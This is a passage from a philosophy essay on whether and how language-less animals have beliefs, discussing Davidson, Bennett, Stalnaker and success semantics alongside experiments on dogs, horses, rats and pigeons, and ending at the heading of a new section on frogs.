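Davidson asks for a description, and descriptions are built out of concepts. Perhaps Bruno thinks of Henrik in ways that aren't descriptions. While the man in the veil is in the hall, Bruno is in perceptual contact with him. Bruno follows him with his eyes, turns when he moves, and could tell him apart from a second beekeeper who came in behind him. As with Burge's Alfred and the apple, this contact could make Bruno's belief a belief about that man, whether or not Bruno has a description that fits only him. Bruno can also recognise Henrik by his smell and his step, an ability he keeps when Henrik is out of the house.

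We can then explain Bruno's behaviour by saying that he has two ways of keeping track of one man. He links danger to the man he is watching and friendliness to the man he recognises by smell and step, and the smoke and the limp prevent him from recognising the man he is watching. This explains the growling, the whining at the window and the warm welcome when the disguise comes off. Although we use the word "smoke", we don't claim that Bruno believes anything about smoke. We are describing his way of thinking from the outside, by what triggers it. Crimmins and Perry did something similar for Lois when they said that belief reports refer to ways of thinking without spelling them out. We could test this explanation by having Henrik wash off the smoke and walk normally but keep the veil on. If it is correct, Bruno should calm down.

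Couto discusses a related proposal, that Fido can tell his owner from other people by perceptible features without having the concept of an owner. She calls this a strong argument and doesn't try to refute it, but she thinks it misses Davidson's point. Snails, plants and heat-seeking missiles also discriminate between things in their surroundings. On her reading of Davidson, we may attribute beliefs to a creature only if it discriminates for a reason and could have done otherwise.

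Davidson asked how the dog could be thinking of the tree, and perceptual tracking is an answer to that question. This reply raises a different question, whether a creature that tracks something also has beliefs about it. A missile uses heat for only one purpose, whereas Bruno can use his information about where the man is to avoid him, to guard the stairs or to slip past him to the food bowl, so Bruno does better on Starzak and Newen's test for belief. If Davidson requires more of believers, such as a grasp of what it is to have a reason, he needs a separate argument for that requirement.

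It is also hard to say what Bruno is tracking. His growl has many causes besides Henrik, such as the light reaching his eyes and the smoke reaching his nose. Davidson thought that nothing about a creature considered on its own could single out one of these causes as the object of a thought. He argued that a second creature makes this possible. If two creatures respond to the same thing and to each other's responses, we can look for the object at the point where the two causal chains meet.

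Ludwig replies that there are many such points. Suppose two people cry out at the same moment while watching the television news. What happened on the screen caused both cries, but so did the signal that drives the screen and what happened in the studio. Adding a second viewer doesn't help us determine which of these they were reacting to. So if the number of causes is a problem for tracking, communication doesn't solve it, and Bruno is no worse off than the two viewers.

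### Does a belief about a tree need many others?

In a transparent report, we leave out how the dog thinks of the tree, but we still claim that his belief is about the tree. Armstrong assumed that we are justified in claiming this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson's argument from holism is meant to challenge this assumption.

Davidson holds that a belief can be about something only if the believer has many other beliefs about it, most of them true. To have a belief about a tree, the dog would need general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. He could lack any one of these, but if he had hardly any of them, we would have no reason to say that his belief was about a tree. Similarly, unless he takes cats to be solid animals that persist through change, it isn't clear why we should say that his belief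 is about a cat rather than the surface of a cat or a brief stage in its history. Davidson sees no adequate grounds for attributing these general beliefs to a creature that can't speak, so he concludes that we can't justify even a transparent report of what it believes.

Stich quotes an example from Davidson about people. We often say that some of the ancients believed that the earth was flat. But the earth is one of a group of large, cool, solid bodies that circle a very large, hot star. Davidson asks whether we can be certain that someone who believed none of this was thinking about the earth.

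It seems fairly certain that someone can have a belief about a thing without thinking of it as the kind of thing it is. We say the ancients were wrong to believe the earth was flat because the earth they stood on and ploughed isn't flat. They may have had no concept of a planet, but they didn't need to think of the earth as a planet to have a belief about it. Similarly, someone who sees a tree in the fog and takes it for a tall man has a false belief about the tree, even though she doesn't think of it as a tree.

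So the argument is weak against the first part of the belief report, "Of that oak", but stronger against what comes after it. Armstrong needs the dog to have a concept that applies to much the same pairs of things as our "went up", and it is hard to see how the dog could have one if he believed nothing else about climbing. But a dog who waits at the foot of the tree and watches the branches seems to expect a few things of an animal that has gone up.

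Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that holism seems to imply that no two people can have beliefs about the same things, since no two people have all the same beliefs about, say, cats. This is a good objection if the background beliefs have to be the same. But Davidson requires only that most of them be true, and Stich, who defends a similar principle, requires a substantial overlap with our own beliefs. Both can therefore allow that two people with different opinions are thinking about cats.

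However, if some differences are acceptable, Davidson has to explain why the dog's differences from us are too great. A dog's behaviour suggests that he expects trees to stay where they are, block his way, carry the scent of other dogs and have cats in them. In *Making Sense of Animals*, Hurley argues that we can often make "patchy sense" of what animals do, and that they can have reasons for acting that are tied to certain contexts. On this view, the dog's beliefs about trees could support one another and guide his chases without being connected to any beliefs about soil or fire.

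It is plausible that we can't identify some general beliefs without speech. In a passage that Couto quotes, Davidson says it would be absurd to try to find out, without asking, whether someone believes that there is a largest prime number. But we can find out whether the dog expects cats to come down from trees by seeing whether he waits.

### Does belief require the concept of belief?

A transparent report still contains the word "believes". If a dog can't believe anything, it makes no difference how carefully we choose the rest of the words. What Roskies calls Davidson's Master Argument would defeat both kinds of report:

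1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
2. A creature has the concept of belief only if it has a language.
3. So a creature without language has no beliefs.

Davidson supports the first premise with an example about surprise. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. He could stop believing the coin was there without being surprised. To be surprised, he must notice the contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now, which requires a belief about a belief. Davidson thinks that anyone with a general stock of beliefs must be capable of such surprise, and so must understand that beliefs can be false.

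Malcolm distinguished between being aware of something and being aware that one is aware of it, and he thought that only the second requires language. On his view, a dog could therefore believe that the cat went up the oak without being able to reflect on that belief. Davidson replied that belief itself requires the ability to have beliefs about beliefs.

Donald Weiss tried to describe a creature that had this ability but no language. Arthur is a kind of superdog from another planet, who lives alone on Earth while people observe him through a one-way mirror. He finds a piece of shiny metal, heats it and tries to hammer it into shape, but it won't bend. He tries again, more slowly, and fails. After pacing up and down, he sits still for fifteen minutes, staring ahead. Then he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, heats the metal again and hammers it successfully. Davidson complained that Weiss's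 wording assumed what Weiss was trying to show, but thought he was on the right track, because if Arthur was surprised, he had beliefs and could reflect on them.

So the argument has to rely on its second premise to exclude Arthur. Davidson says that a creature could tell colours and shapes apart, learn new skills and respond to new things as it had to similar ones, without grasping the difference between what it believes and what is true. People who talk to each other clearly do grasp it, because they can disagree about a world that they know they share. Davidson admits he can't prove that talking is the only way to acquire this idea, but he offers an analogy. Someone who could never move from one spot could see which direction things were in but couldn't work out how far away they were, because that would require looking from a second position. Davidson thinks that we likewise need a second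 point of view, that of another speaker, to get the idea of an objective world.

Ludwig points out that one thinker can have two points of view at different times. He imagines seeing what he takes to be a man on a hillside. Two minutes later, from closer up, he sees only a small withered tree in the same place. He has to give up one of his beliefs, and if he has the concept of belief, he can use it to judge that he was wrong before, without anyone else being involved. Even if a second thinker is necessary, Ludwig sees no reason why it has to share a language with the first, unless we assume that only speakers can think, which is what Davidson set out to show. Ludwig's argument removes Davidson's reason for saying that an animal couldn't have the concept of belief, though it doesn't prove that any animal has it.

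Roskies argues that the two premises seem true together only because "the concept of belief" changes meaning between them. She considers three possible meanings.

It could mean a full understanding of belief, including how people come to have false ones. Psychologists test for this by asking children, for example, where someone will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. According to many researchers, children don't pass until they are about four. But children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and nobody doubts that they have beliefs, so the first premise is false on this reading. Some experiments that rely less on language suggest that infants of about fifteen months already understand false belief. If they do, the first premise may still be true, but the second is false.

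The phrase could mean no more than an understanding that the world may differ from how one takes it to be. Davidson's example of the coin suggests this reading. But Roskies thinks infants already have this understanding. In an experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds watched someone put two toys behind a screen, one after the other. They looked longer if there was only one toy when the screen came down. Monkeys, which never learn to speak, also look longer when something violates their expectations. On this reading, Roskies rejects the second premise.

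Finally, having the concept of belief could mean being able to attribute mental states to oneself or others. Roskies cites evidence that low-ranking primates approach food in front of a dominant male only when he can't see it, which suggests that some creatures without language can do this in a simple form. She found no compelling evidence that any of them attribute beliefs in particular, so attributing beliefs may require language. But Davidson gives no argument that a creature must be able to attribute beliefs to others to have beliefs itself.

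Roskies's evidence from infants is less conclusive than she suggests. A baby who looks longer has registered that the scene doesn't match what she expected, but she may not have noticed a contrast between her earlier belief and her present one, which is what Davidson means by surprise. Lift doors that reopen when they meet an obstacle also respond to a mismatch, and they have no concept of belief. As Couto notes, Davidson seems to have dropped surprise from later versions of the argument and relied directly on the concept of belief.

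But if surprise requires this much, the first premise is harder to defend. Perhaps a creature with beliefs must be able to correct them when they turn out to be false. Davidson needs the much stronger claim that it must also be able to think of its earlier belief as a mistake. The coin example shows that we do this when we are surprised, but not that a dog must do it when it finds no cat in the oak and goes to search the maple.

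## Experiments on how animals think of things

Malcolm's dog barked up one tree on one afternoon, and many that-clauses fit a single chase. Suppose we could watch him chase cats for a month and vary the conditions. We could block his view at the last moment and see whether he runs to the tree the cat climbed last time. If he does, the earlier chase probably affects how he thinks of the tree. If he runs to the nearest tree instead, we have no reason to mention the earlier chase when we report his belief.

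### Bennett's method

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, turned this idea into a method. Beliefs explain behaviour only together with desires, so we have to test claims about both at once. This seems to make it too easy to fit any explanation to the facts. For example, we could say that an animal screams at an eagle because it wants to eat the eagle and thinks the scream will kill it.

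Bennett relies on two constraints to exclude explanations like this. An animal's beliefs depend on its surroundings and on what its senses can pick up, and we can check both. Its basic desires stay much the same unless its condition changes in ways we can discover, for example because it has just eaten. If the animal screamed because it wanted to eat the eagle, it should take an interest in a dead eagle tomorrow.

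In Bennett's main example, an animal gives a particular call whenever it sees a clear sky with a black patch near the middle that fills at least 1% of its visual field. Here are two explanations:

- The animal has a disposition, innate or learned, to make that noise at that sight.
- The animal wants its group to be safe, thinks it sees a predator and calls to warn the others.

We can test whether the animal is disposed to call at the patch by changing everything else. If it still calls, that explanation gains support. But we may find that it also calls at a certain smell, a growl, a movement in the grass and dozens of other stimuli. We could add a new disposition for each one, or look for a single faint smell or high-pitched sound that was present every time. If there isn't one, the only thing the occasions have in common may be that each gave the animal evidence of a predator nearby.

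According to Bennett, we may use a that-clause and say that the animal believes that there is a predator nearby if this helps us to bring all the occasions under one description, and nothing simpler does. We also have to suppose that the animal thinks calling will make the others safer, since only beliefs about means connect directly with both desires and behaviour.

The method can also help us choose between two that-clauses. Suppose every dangerous thing the animal has met was a predator. Then "there is a predator nearby" and "there is something dangerous nearby" would fit its calls equally well. If it also calls when a grass fire approaches, "predator" was too narrow. That call favours "something dangerous", although Davidson doubted that anything in the behaviour of a creature without language could favour one candidate over another.

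Some rival accounts of an animal's concepts predict exactly the same behaviour. Bennett imagines an animal that seems to have the concepts of one, two and three but not four. Someone might say that it has the concept of four but can use it only to compare groups of four with other groups. No test would refute this, but Bennett would still reject it unless the rest of our theory of the animal gave us a reason to add both the concept and an obstacle to using it.

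Many researchers would reject it under a more general rule, that we should never credit an animal with more sophisticated states than we need to explain what it does. When a chimpanzee called Sherman signed for a rake, it is enough to suppose that he wanted another chimpanzee, Austin, to bring it. He may also have wanted Austin to *think* that he wanted it, but we don't need this to explain what he did. Bennett agrees about Sherman, but he came to regard the rule as merely good advice for a planet where most mental life happens to be simple. If two explanations predict different behaviour, we should find out which prediction is right.

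Reports like the rejected one about Sherman, in which an animal wants another to believe something, are the hardest to justify. Suppose the companions of our calling animal run, freeze or climb, depending on where they are. The caller may want them to believe there is a predator nearby, or it may have learned only that they don't get eaten if it calls. Bennett thinks we could rule out the simpler explanation only with information that has many unrelated uses, such as the location of something the animals could eat, shelter under or crack coconuts with. He suspects no actual animal would meet this standard, though he thinks it is too early to be sure. If Davidson were right that believers need the concept of belief, we would need such evidence before crediting an animal with any belief. Bennett's method lets us say the animal believes there is a predator nearby without first showing that it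 has any thoughts about beliefs.

### Matching voices with faces

A dog that fails to recognise its disguised master has two ways of keeping track of one man and doesn't connect them. To test whether animals normally make such connections, experimenters can play a voice and then show a face that does or doesn't match it.

Adachi, Kuwahata and Fujita (2007), in *Dogs recall their owner's face upon hearing the owner's voice*, tested 28 pet dogs of various breeds. Each dog faced a covered screen while a loudspeaker played the voice of either its owner or a stranger of the same sex, calling the dog's name five times. An experimenter then uncovered the screen to show a photograph of the owner's or the stranger's face for 30 seconds. Each dog had four trials, one for each combination of voice and face.

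The dogs looked longer when the face didn't match the voice. If matching had made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur by chance less than 2% of the time (p = 0.017). The effect didn't detectably depend on whose face appeared. Adachi and colleagues conclude that dogs call up an image of their owner's face when they hear the owner's voice. They showed only one photograph at a time, so the dogs couldn't have compared two faces and picked the better match. But the dogs might have formed no image in advance and noticed the mismatch only when the face appeared.

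The dogs also looked longer at their owner's face after a stranger's voice, although an unfamiliar voice could hardly have called up a particular face. Adachi and colleagues suggest that the dogs expected *not* to see their owner. A simpler possibility is that they expected somebody familiar after a familiar voice and somebody unfamiliar after an unfamiliar one. Since each dog knew only one of the two people, we can't tell from the experiment whether the dog expected its owner in particular or just someone it knew.

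Proops, McComb and Reby (2008), in *Cross-modal individual recognition in domestic horses (Equus caballus)*, avoided this problem by using only familiar animals. According to the University of Sussex's *New research shows how horses recognise their neighbours* (2008), 24 horses each watched a member of their herd walk past and disappear from view. A loudspeaker near where it disappeared then played a call from either the same horse or another herd member. The listeners turned towards the loudspeaker sooner and looked for longer if the call came from the other horse. They knew both horses, so they must have been responding to more than the call's familiarity.

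Horses can match people's voices with their appearance, too. Scientific American's *Horse Hearers Know Who's Talking* describes a test in which 32 horses faced a familiar trainer and a stranger. The horses looked almost exclusively at the trainer when they heard the trainer's voice. When they heard the stranger's voice, they were about equally likely to look at either person, so they didn't seem to reason that an unknown voice couldn't be the trainer's. In another test, with ten familiar trainers, the horses looked sooner and for longer at the person whose voice they heard.

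Even a test with familiar individuals doesn't rule out every other explanation. *Horses cross-modally recognize women and men* (Gouyet, Ringhofer and colleagues, 2023) reports that horses can match human voices to faces by sex. A horse might therefore match a man's voice to his face without recognising him, if the only other person present is a woman. To show that an animal recognises an individual, experimenters need to use pairs of individuals who are otherwise as similar as possible.

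Suppose a horse, the listener, has just seen a mare called Patch go behind a barn. We could report that the listener believes the horse she just saw is behind the barn, or that she believes the horse with a certain whinny is there. Lois could accept one report of this kind about Superman and reject the other. If the listener similarly had two unconnected ways of thinking of Patch, one by her looks and one by her voice, another horse's call from behind the barn shouldn't surprise her. The experiment with herd members counts against the two being unconnected.

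The horse experiment leaves open whether the listener thinks that the horse she saw is the horse with that whinny. She may only have learned that a certain sound goes with a certain look, as we expect thunder after lightning. In *Seeing who we hear and hearing who we see*, a commentary on the experiment, Seyfarth and Cheney distinguish using a sound to form a visual image from recognising an individual, and they credit the horses with both. Recognition, as they describe it, involves a rich set of cues and a sense of the individual's place among others.

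Further experiments could test whether what a horse learns about Patch by sight affects how it responds to her voice. For example, if Patch silently steals the horse's hay, it might later move away from its feed when it hears her behind a wall. A simple association could produce one such result, because the sound might call up the sight and the sight might call up the loss of the hay. But if many different lessons carried over, and each affected the horse's behaviour appropriately, the simplest description would be that it takes the sight and the sound to belong to one animal. This would still give no evidence about whether the horse thinks of Patch as the oldest mare in the yard.

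### What the rat is pressing for

Looking at a loudspeaker isn't obviously a way of getting anything, so it is weak evidence of belief on Bennett's account. In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a stricter test, which they restate in *Folk Psychology Won’t Go Away* (1995). They hold that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends on a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action will lead to it. By this standard, the horses and dogs have shown that they connect sights with sounds, but not that they have beliefs about anybody.

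Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal acts on a belief about what its action will bring. When a hungry rat presses a lever for sugar pellets, there are two obvious explanations. The pellets may have strengthened a habit of pressing when the lever is in view, or the rat may press because it wants pellets and believes that pressing brings them. The two explanations predict the same behaviour until something changes how much the rat wants the pellets.

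Adams and Dickinson made that change in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press the lever, then let the rats eat the pellets and made them ill with an injection of lithium chloride. After several rounds of this, the rats ate fewer pellets than rats that had received the pellets and the injections at separate times. For the test, the rats returned to the lever, but pressing no longer delivered anything. If pressing was a habit, it should have been as strong as before, because nothing bad had ever followed it. But if the rats pressed to get pellets, those that had developed an aversion to pellets should have pressed less, and they did. Because no pellets came during the test, the rats couldn't have learned at the lever that pressing now led to something unpleasant.

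Experiments with two levers answer the objection that the rats were simply unwell or less eager to do anything. Rats learn that one lever delivers food pellets and the other a sugar solution, and the experimenters then let them fill up on one of the two. Afterwards, the rats press less on the lever that used to deliver it. They must therefore have some record of which lever delivers which outcome, and a report that they believe only that the levers bring "something nice" would leave this out.

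Researchers have made the outcomes even more alike. In one series of experiments, thirsty rats learned several responses, each of which brought one of two drinks that differed slightly in flavour. If the experimenters then paired one flavour with illness, the rats made less use of the response that had produced it, and if they paired a flavour with sugar, the rats made more use of its response. To explain this, we have to report that the rats connected each response with a drink *of a particular flavour*, which is a finer distinction than many sceptics would expect from a rat.

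The most useful result for choosing that-clauses is one that Heyes and Dickinson present as a warning. Dickinson and Dawson found that rats trained to work for a sugar solution changed how hard they worked when they became thirsty instead of hungry, but only if they had already had both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who expected the change without giving the rats that experience might have concluded that they had no relevant beliefs or desires, when in fact she had failed to change what they wanted.

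The solution is sweet and quenches thirst. If a rat has never drunk it while thirsty, its behaviour fits "the rat believes that pressing brings the sweet liquid" but not "the rat believes that pressing brings something that will quench its thirst", because a thirsty rat with the second belief should respond to the change. The rat's behaviour therefore favours one description of the liquid over the other, without the rat saying anything. A critic could answer that the rat does believe that the solution quenches thirst, but doesn't want to quench its thirst. Given Bennett's constraint on desires, this is hard to accept if the same rat drinks water whenever it is thirsty.

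These experiments are still consistent with many different reports of what the rat believes. We can't tell from them whether the rat thinks of what it does as pressing a lever or as pushing down the thing on the wall. They also don't show that the rat believes pressing *makes* the pellet come, rather than just that a pellet comes after pressing.

### The pigeon that pecks its dinner away

Experimenters can study the difference between "makes" and "comes after" by giving an animal food only if it does *not* respond. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. The experimenters then made pecking cancel the food. After a while, the pigeon stopped pecking, so food followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and such cycles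 can often continue indefinitely.

Trials in which the pigeon got food without pecking revived its pecking. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, those trials should have made it less inclined to peck. This rules out the report that the pigeon believes that pecking the signal will get it food. The pigeon may still expect food when the signal appears, and this expectation may make it peck, much as the smell of dinner makes people's mouths water.

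The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had objected to an earlier experiment of this kind, in which Hershberger's chicks kept approaching a food bowl although moving away would have worked better. Allen and Bekoff suggested that the chicks might still believe that approaching worked, because they got food about 30% of the time. The pigeon's cycles are a good reply to this objection, since occasional success after pecking can't explain why success *without* pecking brings the pecking back.

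Allen and Bekoff also argued that a belief might cause behaviour that isn't a sensible way to get anything. Heyes and Dickinson accept that this is possible, but ask how we could then distinguish a belief from a state that has no content at all. They warn that unless we can say what would count against attributing a belief, we will end up using beliefs to explain why sunflowers turn towards the sun. Behaviour that suits the animal's normal surroundings isn't enough to show belief either, because evolution can produce a fixed routine that looks sensible until an experimenter changes what it leads to.

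It is reasonable to demand that a test for belief be able to give a negative result, but the pigeon's failure counts only against explaining this pecking by a belief about what pecking does. If the same pigeon learned to press a pedal for grain and stopped pressing when it no longer wanted the grain, we would have good evidence that it had a belief about the pedal, even if it kept pecking at signals it should have left alone.

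### Making words to fit the tests

Experiments that show which features of a thing matter to an animal can also help us define words for reporting its beliefs, such as "chewbone". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Allen and Bekoff, and also Bermúdez, with proposing such words. Bermúdez combines the proposal with a theory on which true beliefs lead to actions that satisfy our desires.

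Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, explains how we could specify what a dog believes when it chases a squirrel up a tree. The word "squirrel" has associations for us that the dog presumably lacks, such as that squirrels are related to rats. If we compare what dogs and people can tell apart and what they associate with what, we can keep using "squirrel" but explicitly cancel the associations that don't apply. The report may be long-winded, but Allen sees no reason in principle why we couldn't do this.

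We could do the same for Dickinson and Dawson's rats by calling the solution "sweetwet" and explaining that a rat recognises sweetwet by its taste and will work for it when hungry, but hasn't yet connected it with relief from thirst. We could then use "The rat believes that pressing brings sweetwet" to predict that making the rat thirsty won't change its pressing until it has drunk the solution while thirsty. After that, we would have to change the explanation of the word or use another word.

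With the word "chewbone" we can likewise write a that-clause for Fido, which we could not do with Stich's list of triggers. But this answer to Stich is empty if the word means only "whatever triggers Fido's bone response", because then we explain nothing by saying that he responded because he thought there was a chewbone in front of him. The word has to help us predict something other than the response we used to define it. If we fix its meaning by watching what Fido gnaws, we can test whether he also digs for the same things, guards them from other dogs, looks for them where he left them, and stops digging when he has had enough of them. If he does all this, the report that he believes there is a chewbone in the yard connects several kinds of behaviour that a list of triggers leaves separate.

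Stich's requirement that a believer share enough of our related beliefs is harder to meet. He adds in a footnote that missing beliefs do as much damage as false ones. Allen's method seems to make the requirement even harder to meet, because each time we cancel an association of "squirrel" or "bone", we remove a belief that Fido would otherwise have shared with us. If we cancelled nearly all the associations, it would be hard to say what the word still contributed.

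The best reply is that the tests can add to the beliefs we attribute to an animal as well as rule some out. Fido shares some of our beliefs about bones, and we might discover that he also expects them to disappear if another dog finds them. To describe what he thinks, we only have to set aside the rest of what we know about bones. Parents do something similar when a toddler calls dogs, cats and foxes "doggie". They quickly learn what she means and can tell each other that she thinks there is a "doggie" in the garden, although they wouldn't call a fox that themselves. Unlike Fido, the toddler has a word, but her parents learned what it covers mainly by watching what she applied it to.

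So stipulation answers the objection about the list of triggers, although a listener who hasn't heard the explanation of "chewbone" won't understand the report. Stipulation also doesn't guarantee that only one explanation of the new word will fit, since two researchers could agree on every test and still give slightly different accounts of what a chewbone is to Fido.

Whether one of them must then be wrong depends on what a belief is, which Bennett leaves open. If a belief is a state inside the animal, and behaviour is only evidence of it, one account could be correct even though no test of behaviour favours it. If having a belief is just behaving in a certain complex pattern, the researchers have described the same belief in two ways. Bennett imagines discovering that an animal's brain contains thousands of separate mechanisms, one for each combination of input and output, and nothing that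 unites them. He is sometimes strongly inclined to say that the animal would still have the belief.

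## Accounts of belief content that do not require language

Two researchers could agree about which bones Fido digs up and which he ignores, and still disagree about what he believes. Whether one of them must be wrong depends on what gives a belief its content. Davidson and Stich both appeal to the believer's other beliefs, and a speaker has far more of these than a dog. Other philosophers define content without mentioning language or many other beliefs. If one of their definitions is correct, Fido's beliefs can be true or false just as ours can, and the only remaining question is how closely our sentences match them.

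### The possibilities a belief leaves open

When Malcolm's dog barks up the oak, he is doing something that would help him get the cat if the cat were up there. Robert Stalnaker, who suggested that a child could half believe that Daddy is a doctor, built a theory of belief on this kind of observation. In his book *Inquiry* (1984), he proposed roughly this:

S believes that P if and only if S is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy S's desires in a world where P and S's other beliefs were true.

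The content of a belief is then the set of possible situations in which it is true. The dog's belief separates the situations in which the cat is in that tree from those in which it isn't, and he doesn't need a sentence to separate them.

Stalnaker holds that a that-clause picks out a set of possible situations, so sentences that are true in exactly the same situations are interchangeable in it. If Kripke is right that one man couldn't have been two different men, Superman flies in exactly the situations where Clark Kent does, and exchanging the names doesn't change the content. Replacing "the cat went up that oak" with Davidson's "the cat went up the oldest tree in sight" does change the content, because the cat could be in the oak while an older tree stands beside it. If the dog would behave in the same way however old the trees were, his belief leaves their ages open, and only the report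 that mentions the oak is correct.

We can also use possible situations to describe what Bruno believed when he growled at his master in the beekeeper's suit. Lewis described a world in which everything would be as Pierre takes it to be, and we can do the same for Bruno. In the situations that fit his beliefs, the man in the hall is a stranger, and the man who smells of soap is still on his way home. It makes sense there to growl at the first and wait at the window for the second. We describe these situations in ordinary English words, but we don't claim that Bruno has matching concepts. This description explains his behaviour, which the transparent reports about Henrik couldn't do.

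A drawback of Stalnaker's account is that it can't distinguish necessarily equivalent contents. Every truth of arithmetic is true in all possible situations, so anyone who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 would believe every theorem. Stalnaker replied that someone who learns a theorem learns something about a sentence, namely that it expresses a truth. Dogs can't learn this about a sentence, but they don't learn theorems either, so the reply doesn't need to cover them.

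A more relevant case is a pigeon that has learned to peck at triangles. A closed figure with straight sides has three sides if and only if it has three corners. "The pigeon believes that this figure has three sides" and "the pigeon believes that this figure has three corners" therefore seem to report the same content, although the pigeon may be attending only to the corners. We could find out by erasing the middle of each side in one test and the corners in another. But these test drawings have three corners without three complete sides, or the reverse, so they are possible situations that fit only one of the descriptions. In general, experimenters separate two descriptions by producing such a situation, and Stalnaker can use the same situation to distinguish the contents. His theory therefore misses fewer distinctions between beliefs when we apply it to pigeons than when we apply it to mathematicians.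 It may still miss some, since two ways of recognising a figure could differ only in how long they take.

Jon Barwise and John Perry proposed a finer division, based on situations. These are limited parts of the world, whereas Stalnaker's possibilities settle everything. A situation in which a cat is in a tree need not settle anything about the moon. "The cat is in the tree" and "the cat is in the tree, and the moon is either full or not full" are true in the same complete worlds, but only the second requires a situation that includes the moon. *Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001), a doctoral dissertation, uses both theories to defend the view that animals have beliefs, and finds Barwise and Perry's more useful. It argues against the "specificity argument", which holds that animals have no beliefs because we can't specify precisely enough what they believe. That argument loses much of its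 force if contents don't have the structure of sentences, because a belief can then be definite even if no single sentence expresses it best.

The American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1990 that someone believes that P if, given their desires and circumstances, they are disposed to act as though a certain state of affairs obtained. A state of affairs consists of things and their properties and relations, so the dog believes that the cat is in the oak if he is disposed to act as though *that* animal were in *that* tree. The that-clause specifies the state of affairs. We can exchange two names for the cat, since the cat itself is part of the state of affairs, but we can't exchange two predicates just because they are true of the same things.

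Marcus accepted the surprising consequence that nobody believes that Superman isn't Clark Kent, since nothing could make one man into two. On her view, when Lois finds out the truth, she should say that she only thought she believed they were different men. But Lois's mistake affected what she did for years, and we still need some way to describe it. Bruno's case is just as awkward, because he acts both as if Henrik were dangerous and as if Henrik were friendly. Stalnaker can describe a situation in which both ways of acting make sense, whereas Marcus's states of affairs can include only the one man.

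### The chicken and the caterpillar

The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey suggested another definition in passing, in his half of the symposium *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927). His example is a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences. If we say the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous, he suggested, we could mean that its actions are useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous. More generally, any actions "might be called a belief that p" if p is necessary and sufficient for them to be useful. The belief is true if p, that is, if the actions are useful.

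Philosophers now call theories of this kind success semantics. Suppose that all and only the poisonous caterpillars in the chicken's farmyard have yellow stripes. The chicken recognises them by the stripes, but avoiding a striped caterpillar is useful only if it is poisonous. If a harmless one had stripes, the chicken would miss a meal by avoiding it. The right that-clause therefore contains "poisonous" and not "striped". Stich's list of shapes and molecules did almost the reverse, since it recorded how Fido recognises bones. Terms are interchangeable in the that-clause if swapping them leaves the condition for success the same, as it does with two names for one caterpillar but not with two predicates that merely happen to fit the same caterpillars.

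The "only if" in Ramsey's definition is too strong, because the chicken can benefit from leaving even a harmless caterpillar alone if a hawk is watching the leaf. Ramsey offered the definition only for simple beliefs and went on to discuss beliefs that people express in words. In 1990, J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs, proposing that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action the belief would cause, when combined with any given desire, fulfils that desire.

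In *Success semantics*, Nanay (2012) discusses two objections to Whyte. The first is that if I want cookies and believe they are in the cupboard, whether I get them also depends on my other beliefs, such as where I think the cupboard is. The usual reply treats beliefs like unknowns in a set of equations. My belief about the cookies combines with different beliefs in different actions, and its content is what it contributes to the success of all of them. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that I may fail even if all my beliefs are true, because the cupboard is locked and I have never thought about the lock.

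Whyte answered that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way, so someone who finds the cupboard locked had a false belief. But, as Nanay points out, people often try things without being sure that they will work. They only need to lack the belief that something will stop them, which isn't the same as believing that nothing will. Whyte could instead define the extra belief as whatever else has to be true to guarantee success. Then true beliefs would guarantee success, but only by definition.

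Nanay therefore restricts the theory to states that directly guide action, such as those that aim a hand at a cup, and he doesn't count these as beliefs. His revised theory might explain what guides Fido's paw as he digs, but not what Fido believes about the bone before he gets up. González de Prado Salas argues in *Still Unsuccessful* (2018) that even the revised versions leave problems unsolved.

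In *Thinking without Words* (2003), José Bermúdez used success semantics to report what animals think. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that true beliefs are "functions from desires to action" that lead thinkers to satisfy their desires. If Fido wants to chew the bone, his belief makes him dig by the fence. If he wants to keep another dog away from it, the same belief makes him stand guard by the fence. Both actions succeed only if the bone is by the fence, so that is what he believes. In a review of the book, also titled *Thinking without Words*, Carruthers calls Bermúdez's approach extremely cautious because it allows animals at best a "proto-rationality" quite unlike human rationality.

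To find out what Fido believes in this way, we have to know what he wants. Bermúdez proposes that a desire is for whatever state of affairs would, in the right way, end the behaviour that the desire causes. On this account, hunger is a desire for food because a hungry animal stops looking for food once it has eaten. Jerry Fodor attacked this proposal in his review of *Thinking without Words* in the London Review of Books. He pointed out that an animal storing food for later goes on collecting it after eating, and that people who want salted peanuts usually want more once they get them.

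The peanut example is a serious problem for success semantics, which explains belief in terms of the satisfaction of desires. If we can't say what satisfies a desire without knowing what the animal believes, the explanation is circular. The experiments with rats and levers suggest how we might discover the content of a desire, but Bermúdez needs to explain what that content consists in.

Fodor's more general complaint is that Bermúdez confuses what thoughts are with how we can find out about them. Physicists may never be able to test string theory, but whether strings exist doesn't depend on whether anyone can detect them. Likewise, if animals think in an inner language, that explains their thoughts, even if it gives us no way to discover what those thoughts are. This seems right as a defence of the inner language. It is less damaging to success semantics, because a philosopher can defend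 that as a theory of what content is without promising that we can always discover it.

Another worry is that success semantics ties content too closely to success for content to explain it. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* attributes this objection to Peter Godfrey-Smith and argues against it. Suppose we say that Fido found the bone because he had a true belief about where it was. Under Ramsey's definition, this means that Fido was in a state that leads to success if the bone is by the fence, and that the bone was by the fence. This explanation is short but informative, because it implies that Fido's success depended on where the bone was and gives us a reason to expect him to fail if someone moves it.

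### What the frog snaps at

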